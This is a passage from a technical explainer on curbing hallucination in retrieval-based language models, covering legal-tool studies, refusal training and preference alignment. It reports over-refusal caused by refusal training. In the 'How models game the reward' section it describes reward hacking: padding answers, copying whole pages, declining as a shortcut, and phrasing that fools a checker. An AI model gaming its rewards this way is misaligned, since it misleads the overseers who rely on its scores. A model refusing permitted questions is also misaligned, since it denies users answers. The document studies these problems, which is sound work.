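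The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without the necessary citations as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
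| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The study also tested GPT-4 without any documents. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online journal for legal professionals, gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 43%. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing its 33% rate with that 43% is the study's closest measure of the effect of adding retrieval. However, the two systems also differed in other ways, including their instructions.

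Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers instead of the full body of law. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its complete answers, Westlaw in 44% and Ask Practical Law AI in 46%.

Because the tools list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could infer the likely causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 20% in Westlaw. When a question concerned the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 61% in Westlaw. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than better reasoning, while the reverse was true for Westlaw.

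Another common cause was a source that didn't apply, because it came from the wrong court or a later ruling had overturned it. Such sources contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. Lexis+ AI presented one California precedent as good law and supported this by citing the case that overruled it. Such a passage closely matches the question, so text similarity can't rule it out. The search also needs each document's date, court and current status.

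Westlaw flags overruled cases, but its tool may have used those flags badly. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out the flagged cases. If so, it kept the claims most likely to be false but omitted the citations readers needed to check them.

The results are old and come from deliberately difficult questions, so they don't measure the error rate in a lawyer's everyday work. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to describe older versions of the products.

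### Two retrievers and four models

In their Luxembourg study, Das and colleagues could replace the search engine and see what changed, which outsiders can't do with a commercial product. They tested each of four language models with BM25 and with E5, an embedding model. The table gives the answer-level rates for 149 questions on the GDPR in English and 168 on the civil code in French. The study refers to GPT-4o as GPT-4.

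| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

On the GDPR questions, switching from BM25 to E5 cut GPT-4o's rate by about a third but raised GPT-5's by 80%, so the best retriever depends on the model. For Llama, it also depends on the documents, since Llama did better with BM25 on the GDPR and with E5 on the civil code.

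Answer length explains GPT-4o's result. Its claim-level rate on the GDPR was almost the same with both retrievers (2.9% and 3.0%), but it made 13.5 claims per answer with BM25 and only 6.9 with E5. GPT-5's answers also became shorter with E5, but its claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, possibly because the model filled gaps in the retrieved text from memory.

The ranking can also reverse when the questions change. On the 142 questions that a legal expert wrote, GPT-5 did better with E5 than with BM25, at 18.3% against 22.5% on the GDPR and 25.4% against 33.8% on the civil code. These gaps are only three and six answers out of 71, so they may be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to assume that BM25 is the right choice for GPT-5 in general.

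The study's definition of hallucination excludes any claim that a retrieved chunk supports, even if the chunk is irrelevant to the question. The benchmark paper by Das and colleagues measures such claims separately. With Llama and BM25, claims that came from irrelevant chunks and didn't match the reference answer made up 2.0% of all claims on the GDPR, but 13.7% on the civil code, where only 28% of the retrieved chunks were relevant. Some of these claims may be true but irrelevant, and others may come from a rule that doesn't apply.

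This may also explain why the best result, GPT-5's 8.3% on the civil code, is lower than the same system's "strict" rate of 16.6%. The strict rate, which Das and colleagues also report, is supposed to count only claims that contradict the evidence, so it should be the lower of the two. A claim can contradict the reference answer while some retrieved chunk supports it, so the 8.3% probably understates how often the system was wrong.

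The formula for independent errors overestimates the answer-level rate in 15 of the 16 combinations in the table. The exception is GPT-4o with E5 on the GDPR, where the formula gives 19% and the measured rate is 20.1%. The gap is widest for Mixtral with BM25 on the civil code, where the formula gives 68% and the measured rate is 41.1%. Of Mixtral's 69 faulty answers there, 39 contained two or more hallucinated claims. With the same search, GPT-5's predicted rate was 8.7% and its measured rate 8.3%, and 11 of its 14 faulty answers contained just one hallucinated claim. Failed searches may cause much of the clustering in the weaker models, because a model without a relevant passage can invent most of an answer. GPT-5 seems to handle failed searches better.

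Questions with false premises are difficult for retrieval. One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. A search will find passages on assessments and safeguards, but probably none stating that no registry exists, so the model has to notice that the passages don't mention one. The benchmark contains only 13 false-premise questions. GPT-5 with BM25 answered all 13 without hallucinating, while Mixtral with BM25 hallucinated on all five about the civil code.

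GPT-5 hallucinated more on the expert's larger set. On the civil code, its hallucination rate with E5 was 38.7% for false-premise questions and 15.4% for general research. With BM25, the two rates were almost equal, at 32.3% and 30.8%. GPT-4o with E5 hallucinated much less on false-premise questions, at 11.5% for the GDPR and 6.5% for the civil code, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at correcting a user.

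Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy was highest on their 22 false-premise questions. Their grading may explain part of the difference, because for these questions only, they also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

### Why retrieval barely helped with Rust packages

Retrieval works only if it supplies information the model lacks. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* measured how often models writing Rust code refer to packages ("crates") that don't exist. Adding retrieval changed the share of invented names from 21.9% to 20.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from 19.3% to 18.3% for OpenCoder and from 20.1% to 20.4% for Qwen2.5-Coder. In the study of skills for AI agents, by contrast, retrieval removed most invented names.

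For each programming task, the software retrieved the names and descriptions of the five most relevant crates among the 10,000 most downloaded. That would help a programmer who doesn't know which crate to use, but the models usually had a different problem. About 45% of the invented crates were real modules of Rust's standard library, such as "thread", that the code treated as separate packages. Most of the others were slightly wrong versions of real names, and retrieving five crates doesn't correct the name of one that isn't among them. About 86% were within five single-character edits of an existing crate, often because of a missing hyphen, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response".

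The prompt did address the confusion with modules, through a fixed list of the ten that models misused most and an instruction to take them from the standard library. The rates still hardly moved. This may partly be because some correct code was counted as an error, which retrieval can't reduce. A Rust program that has properly imported the "thread" module can refer to it simply as "thread", and the study acknowledges that its software may mistake other names for crates. To catch real errors, the study recommends software that distinguishes crates from modules and looks up each crate name in the official registry.

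## Supervised fine-tuning: teaching the model to use evidence and to decline

A company can train its model to stop guessing when the search finds nothing. Each training example pairs an input, such as a question with some retrieved pages, with a target answer. The training software feeds the model both and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the target. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the target more likely. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

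loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln P(*tᵢ* | input, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the target and *tᵢ* is the *i*-th token. If the model gives "30" a probability of 5% where the target has "30 days", that token adds 3.0 to the sum, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%.

The loss measures how well the model imitates the target, whether or not the target is true. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches behaviour better than facts. A thousand examples of declining when the pages lack an answer all reinforce the same behaviour, whatever their topics, while only the few examples that mention a particular pair of boots reinforce a fact about them. Some researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that training on unfamiliar facts is also harmful, because it rewards a model for stating facts it hasn't learned.

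### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. For 36% of the questions, it never answered correctly, and they classed those facts as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

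The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them reduced its accuracy on new questions. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything. When all the facts were unknown, accuracy fell between the same two points from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

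Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this decline. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% without the replacement.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage on newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they dispute the cause. They taught a model facts about invented places, which had either names resembling real ones, such as "Bergadena", or random codes for names. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points after training with realistic names and 2.1 points after training with codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points with realistic names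 and at most 4 with codes. If the model were learning to answer without knowledge, the codes should have reduced accuracy as much as the names did. The better explanation is that new facts overwrite facts about similar things. However, the test covers only questions the model could answer before this training, so training may still encourage guessing on other questions.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples left factual accuracy 7.4 points below its peak during training but only 2.6 points below its starting point. The harm is therefore much smaller when a data set contains few new facts. A company that retrieves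 its facts has little reason to train the model on them as well.

### Training with relevant and distracting documents

Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone can make a model worse at using documents. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write calls to software hosted on the Hugging Face platform. It scored 61.1% without documents, but adding them at test time cut the score to 42.6%. Their remedy, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), puts documents into the training examples:

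1. Take a question and the document that answers it.
2. Add four distractors, which are documents that don't contain the answer.
3. Have a stronger model write a target that reasons from the relevant document, quotes it and ends with the answer.
4. Remove the relevant document from some of the examples, leaving only distractors.
5. Fine-tune on the result.

RAFT scored 74.0% on the Hugging Face test. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it scored 35.3%, compared with 4.4% for a model fine-tuned without documents and then given them. But GPT-3.5 scored 41.5% on the same test with documents and no fine-tuning. On yes-or-no medical questions, RAFT gained only 1.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Answers in the expected style also score higher, and none of the tests counted hallucinations.

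A shop should change the fourth step so that the target is "Our help pages don't cover this" when the relevant document is missing. RAFT keeps the correct answer as the target in those examples, which forces the model to memorise that answer. That can help when the documents never change, but it trains a shop's model to state a refund period that none of the pages it was given supports.

The data set can be small. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAFT-style training data made from 740 chunks of technical documents and 300 chunks of general text. Each chunk yielded one question, with two distractors. The general text was meant to help the model handle material outside the technical documents.

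### Training answers that cite a passage

RAFT's targets also show how to train a model to cite its sources. Each target contains the supporting sentences, copied word for word between special markers, followed by the conclusion. To build such a data set, the shop can have a model draft answers with quotes and use a text search to discard any draft whose quote isn't on the page. A person then checks a sample to see whether the quotes support the claims. Once the shop has fine-tuned its model on the remaining drafts, the same search can catch invented quotes in live answers.

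Leaving out the quoted reasoning cut RAFT's score from 74.0% to 59.1% on the Hugging Face test, but raised it slightly on another software test. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of reasoning.

A model trained this way can still make false claims alongside a correct answer. In one of the study's examples, which asks for a screenwriter, the RAFT model correctly names David Weissman but says his film *Evolution* stars Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The supplied document lists them as the stars of a different film, *The Family Man*. The study marks the response as correct because the final answer is right.

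### Training refusals where the model lacks knowledge

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first asks the model every training question and compares its answers with the correct ones. It then adds "I am sure" to the target if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, and fine-tunes the model on these targets. The "unsure" targets still contain the correct answer, so the model also trains on facts it got wrong. Another version avoids this by replacing the answer with a refusal.

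Asking once is unreliable, so a company can sample several answers. Suppose the shop asks its model ten times how long the warranty on a brand of boots lasts. The model answers "one year" five times, "six months" three times and "two years", which is correct, twice. A single attempt would have had a one-in-five chance of classing the question as known. If the shop requires at least 50% of the answers to be correct, the question becomes a refusal example, with a target such as "I don't know how long this warranty lasts, but I can ask a colleague." If it requires only 10%, the target remains "two years".

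The cut-off determines how many right answers the shop gives up to avoid errors. The table assumes 1,000 questions. The model gets 400 of them right nine times in ten, 200 six times in ten, 200 two times in ten, and the remaining 200 never. The table also assumes the trained model declines exactly when it was trained to.

| Decline if right in fewer than | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost |
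|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 520 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 520 | 280 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 480 | 120 | 400 | 40 |
| 7 of 10 | 360 | 40 | 600 | 160 |

Raising the cut-off from one to five prevents 160 errors and loses 40 right answers. Raising it from five to seven prevents 80 more errors but loses 120 more right answers. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The best cut-off is therefore the confidence threshold from the penalty rule for base models.

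One version of R-Tuning samples ten answers per question and, instead of setting a threshold, labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", however much the model knows. If a model knew the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, this rule would label at least 400 of those 900 "unsure".

After R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused 95.9% of questions with false premises, compared with 24.1% when the prompt merely allowed it to refuse. Refusal was the correct response to every question in that test, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

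### How refusal training causes needless refusals

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on questions the model should be able to answer if it has the knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions and also tested it on biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions. Each cell shows the percentages of right, declined and wrong answers.

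| Method | General knowledge | Biomedical | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 39 / 6 / 55 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 82 / 0 / 18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40 / 0 / 60 | 53 / 0 / 47 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| R-Tuning | 25 / 57 / 18 | 28 / 66 / 7 | 10 / 88 / 2 |
| KARL | 43 / 41 / 17 | 58 / 33 / 10 | 80 / 9 / 11 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the few refusals that prompting had produced. R-Tuning cut errors sharply, but on the science questions it also cut correct answers from 82% to 10%. The model could correctly answer fewer than half of the questions in its training set, so most of its training targets were probably refusals, and it seems to have learned to refuse in general. KARL avoids most of this over-refusal by using reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on what the model can currently answer.

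Refusal training can also have too little effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), models that search for information still declined only about 10% to 13% of questions after supervised fine-tuning on data that included refusals.

Two other successors to R-Tuning try to choose better training examples. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes needless refusals to conflicting labels, because two similar questions can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and the training itself changes what the model can answer. Its method considers the model's certainty as well as its correctness, and uses a rehearsal run to see how the model's knowledge shifts. *GRAIT* (2025) selects examples and decides how much each one counts by its effect on the model's weights. Both papers report better results than earlier methods.

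The most relevant evidence for a system with retrieval comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, another small open model, with ten retrieved chunks, one or none of which was relevant. In addition to R-Tuning, they tried training with irrelevant chunks in the input, where the target was the answer if the model knew it and a refusal otherwise. The table converts their results into percentages of right, declined and wrong answers.

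| Model | All chunks irrelevant | One relevant chunk |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 11 / 36 / 53 | 86 / 0 / 14 |
| R-Tuning | 8 / 72 / 20 | 79 / 7 / 14 |
| Trained with irrelevant chunks | 33 / 42 / 24 | 64 / 23 / 13 |

Training with irrelevant chunks helped greatly when the search failed. When the search succeeded, the training reduced right answers by 22 per 100 questions and prevented only one error, because the model often declined questions that the relevant chunk answered. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions, this training prevents about 4 errors per 100 questions but loses about 18 right answers. It is worthwhile only if an error does nearly five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

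Adding examples with relevant chunks mostly restored the model's use of them, but it then declined only 6% of questions when every chunk was irrelevant. The target response in the added examples was always an answer. A shop needs to test its model on both successful and failed searches, because the model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Refusals that depend on wording or topic

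A model can learn to refuse because of a cue in the prompt rather than a lack of evidence. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A company that trains with such an instruction must therefore keep it in the production prompt.

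Learning to refuse questions that lead to one kind of error may also not carry over to others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors about subjects a model barely knows from errors based on real associations, such as naming the city where someone worked as their birthplace. A model trained to refuse questions that lead to the first kind refused 28% of those that lead to the second. Training directly on the second kind raised this to only 33%. This suggests that a shop's model may learn to decline questions about an unknown brand but still give a familiar brand's usual warranty for a product that has a different one.

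Counting refusals can also hide hallucinations, because a response may decline and then answer anyway. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found such mixed responses even where training had raised refusal rates above 90%. A test should count "I can't find this, but refunds usually take 30 days" as an answer.

General ability can suffer too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline unknown questions and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching them to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced their general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. A company that fine-tunes a model already trained for safety may not be able to choose the order, so it should retest the model's general ability afterwards.

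### What goes out of date

The model may give a refund period it learned in training even when an up-to-date page in its input states a different one. The shop can reduce this risk by varying the period across training examples, with 14 days on one page and 45 on another, so that the model can lower its loss only by copying from the page.

Refusal labels also become outdated when the base model changes. As Gao and colleagues note, models differ in which questions they can answer, so each needs its own labels. If the shop moves to a better base model and reuses the old data, it will teach the new model to decline questions it can answer. Relabeling 5,000 training questions by asking each one ten times takes 50,000 short answers, which is manageable but has to be repeated every time the model changes.

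### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

Prompting is easy to try and can be changed within minutes, but its effect depends on the model. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B declined 6% of the general-knowledge questions and Qwen2.5-7B declined 33% when given the same option to decline. Qwen still got 45% wrong. Prompting can also cause needless refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models offered an "Unknown" option chose it for 34.5% of answerable items.

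Fine-tuning a small model costs little in computing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four A100 graphics processors, and a further stage of reinforcement learning took about 20 processor-hours. A company probably spends more on writing good target responses, checking them and repeating the work for each new base model.

Most of the evidence for refusal training comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which guess often. Current leading models have less room to improve, and some, such as Gemini 4 Argon, already rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the right one. A company that can use such a model should start with a clear instruction to decline, then measure the errors the model still makes when a search fails. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that needs a small model, perhaps to keep patient records on its own servers or to answer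 millions of similar questions cheaply. It also suits a company whose model keeps breaking a fixed citation format despite instructions in the prompt.

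## Preference alignment: rewarding supported answers

In preference alignment, the company collects several answers to the same question, has people or software judge them, and trains the model towards the better ones and away from the others. This can directly discourage mistakes such as promising free return postage, whereas supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate target answers. Whether preference alignment reduces hallucination depends mainly on what the judges reward.

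### A preference pair from two checked drafts

Suppose a customer writes, "My boots arrived 40 days ago. Can I still send them back?" According to the shop's page, customers can get a refund for 30 days after delivery and store credit until day 90, and they pay return postage. The model writes two drafts, and a checker compares each claim in them with the page.

| Claim about | Draft A | Draft B |
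|---|---|---|
| Outcome after 40 days | Store credit (supported) | Store credit (supported) |
| Deadline | Day 90 (supported) | Day 90 (supported) |
| Return postage | Customer pays (supported) | Free (contradicted) |
| Share supported | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Draft A becomes the preferred answer and draft B the rejected one. The training example consists of the question, the page and both drafts. The drafts differ only in their claims about postage, so the training has a clear target. Most pairs are messier. If the better draft has one error and the worse one has three, training still favours the better draft as a whole, including its error.

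### How a ranked pair changes the model

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduces this loss:

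loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β ln [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the input, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the model stays to the copy. With a large β, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

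At the start, the model and the copy agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes draft A 20 times as likely as before and draft B a twentieth as likely. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.44. Later updates from this pair are weaker because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

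The loss depends only on the gap between the two drafts' likelihoods, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as draft B's likelihood drops further. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write the good answer more often.

### How reward scores change the model

DPO usually works from pairs collected beforehand. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new drafts during training and software scores each one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, repeats four steps:

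1. Sample several answers to one question from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward score.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference, *A*, is that answer's advantage.
4. Make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

If four drafts score 1.0, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, the average is 0.67 and the advantages are about +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the scores, but a later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this step.

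To prevent sudden jumps, the fourth step limits how much each token's probability can usefully change. With *r* for the token's new probability divided by its old one, the model maximises

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

The clip function keeps *r* between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good draft by more than 20% brings no further gain.

When every draft gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If all four drafts promise free postage and are otherwise correct, GRPO can't discourage the promise, because it can only favor some of the answers the model already writes over others.

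### Why people's preferences can favour false detail

Both methods also reinforce errors that the judges miss. A judge who compares the two drafts about boots without opening the policy page may well prefer the one with free postage. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *FLAME* that standard rewards often favour longer, more detailed answers, which tend to contain more false claims. They suggest that a single score for overall quality gives too little weight to factual accuracy.

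Automatic reward models can share this weakness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer that a reward model scored in the 99.8th percentile. The answer looked good because it was long and went through several steps of mathematical reasoning. Training too hard against a reward model can also make a language model needlessly cautious, as examples in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) illustrate.

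A model trained on human preferences can get a smaller share of its claims wrong and still give users more false claims. In a test by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023), Meta's Llama-2-Chat averaged 19.0 correct and 6.4 incorrect claims per biography, an error rate of 25%. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned only on example biographies averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims, an error rate of 30%. The two models' training data also differed, so preference training may not explain the whole gap.

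Rewarding correct reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more factual either. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that the share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in steps. They suspect that training for reasoning models focused on mathematics and coding and neglected factual accuracy.

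### Factuality rewards since 2023

Tian and colleagues replaced human preferences with automatic fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography, so checking thousands of drafts by hand would take too long. The researchers instead had software split each draft into claims, look for support in Wikipedia, and mark the draft with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. Ten drafts about each person gave up to 45 pairs to compare.

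After DPO on these pairs, Llama 2's errors per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and its correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, errors fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer. Human reviewers confirmed that a model trained this way had improved, but on medical questions they measured an accuracy gain of 18 percentage points, while the automatic checker had measured 27.

FLAME shows that preferred answers must not contain facts the model has no way of knowing. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with retrieved documents as the preferred answers and the model's unaided biographies as the rejected ones. The retrieval-based biographies were much more accurate, but training on these pairs with DPO raised the model's errors from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When the researchers instead ranked the model's own drafts by accuracy, errors fell slightly, from 21.8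 to 20.7. A shop can avoid the problem by putting the same policy page in the input for both the preferred and the rejected draft.

The full FLAME method uses separate preference pairs for factual accuracy and for following instructions. Compared with standard alignment, it raised the share of correct claims in biographies by 5.6 points, and a judge rated its answers about as helpful.

Chen and colleagues moved to online training with GRPO. Their reward for an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T* is

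*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

The first term rewards a high share of supported claims and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the influence of detail and of the judge's verdict, respectively. The table shows averages over six tests with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
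|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, share supported and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, share supported and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version with the best factual scores gave the least helpful answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model identified him as an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge largely corrected this. The version with the judge made 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.1, but most long answers still contained errors. The models worked without documents, and no human reviewers checked the results. Fast checking required 32 H100 processors for the claim checker alone.

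A replication study from October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), cast doubt on how well such gains carry over. The researchers rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and the reward by Chen and colleagues, and couldn't fully reproduce any of them. FLAME again improved accuracy, but judges preferred its answers to those from standard alignment only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. When the researchers applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B, they found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. The two exceptions were an improvement in a model that had learned to answer in a word or a short sentence, and a very small gain from the reward by Chen and colleagues.

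The replication by Amatya and colleagues doesn't show that this reward doesn't work, because it used a tenth of the original training, updated only a small add-on to the model, and trained each model only once. But the results suggest that the gains depend heavily on the details of training, so a company should run its own test before relying on a published figure.

Factuality rewards may work better when the checker can compare answers with the right source. *KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about compressed records of users' behaviour. The reward compared each answer with the full records and also considered completeness. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% on 1,000 questions, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. The shop also has a source that settles most questions, its policy page, but its model works from the page itself and probably starts with fewer errors.

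### How models game the reward

A model games its reward when it raises its score without giving better answers. The table applies the judge-assisted version of Chen and colleagues' reward (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) to possible answers about the boots. It assumes the judge prefers only the first of these to the original model's answer.

| Answer | Share supported | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit until day 90, customer pays postage | 3 of 3 | 0.85 |
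| The same, but with free postage | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| "Refunds run for 30 days." | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| "Your options depend on when the boots arrived." | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| The entire returns page, copied out | 25 of 25 | 0.96 |

If the reward were only the share of supported claims, the short, vague and copied answers would score the same as the correct one. Adding 1 to the denominator penalises the short and vague answers, but copying the page then earns the highest reward. Chen and colleagues designed this reward for long answers, which it suits better than a shop's three-claim replies. Amatya and colleagues found that even in long answers, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

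Extra claims can also hide errors. An answer with two errors in ten claims has 80% support, and adding 30 true claims raises this to 95%, but the customer still reads both errors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with both a pass-or-fail reward and a continuous one. If an answer passes only when it has no errors, padding doesn't raise the reward, and the reward matches the answer-level rate.

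Models often learn to avoid errors by shortening their answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a model's answers became brief and uninformative. Rewarding answers that an LLM judge found more informative than the original model's didn't help, possibly because the judge kept preferring the short, accurate ones. A score based on the number of claims relative to the original answer did restore detail. The score stops rising once the new answer has as many claims as the old one, so padding beyond that earns nothing. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards an answer for covering a list of points specific to the question. For the boots, the list could be the outcome, the deadline and who pays postage.

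A model can also learn to decline as a shortcut to reward. One method Amatya and colleagues tested gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right, by the same logic as the penalty rule for base models. In some training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything.

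A model can also learn wording that satisfies the checker. If a checker accepts any sentence that begins "According to our policy", training will make that phrase more common whether or not the policy supports what follows. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) ranks drafts with several checkers, which should make it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them. Checkers also reject some correct claims. On claims where two human reviewers agreed, the checker used by Amatya and colleagues was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would teach a model to leave out some true statements.

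### Rewards from the model's internal activity

Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that work with probes. These are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They trained the probes to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, which could search the web to check claims. The system works as follows:

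1. One probe finds the spans of text that make factual claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination.
2. When that probability is high, the software asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Another pair of probes scores the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the trained model to fool them.
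4. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, combined with ratings for readability and relevance.

The first two steps also run when the finished system answers a question. The model then writes 32 possible responses to each suspect claim, and the software uses the reward probes to pick the best one and inserts it into the answer.

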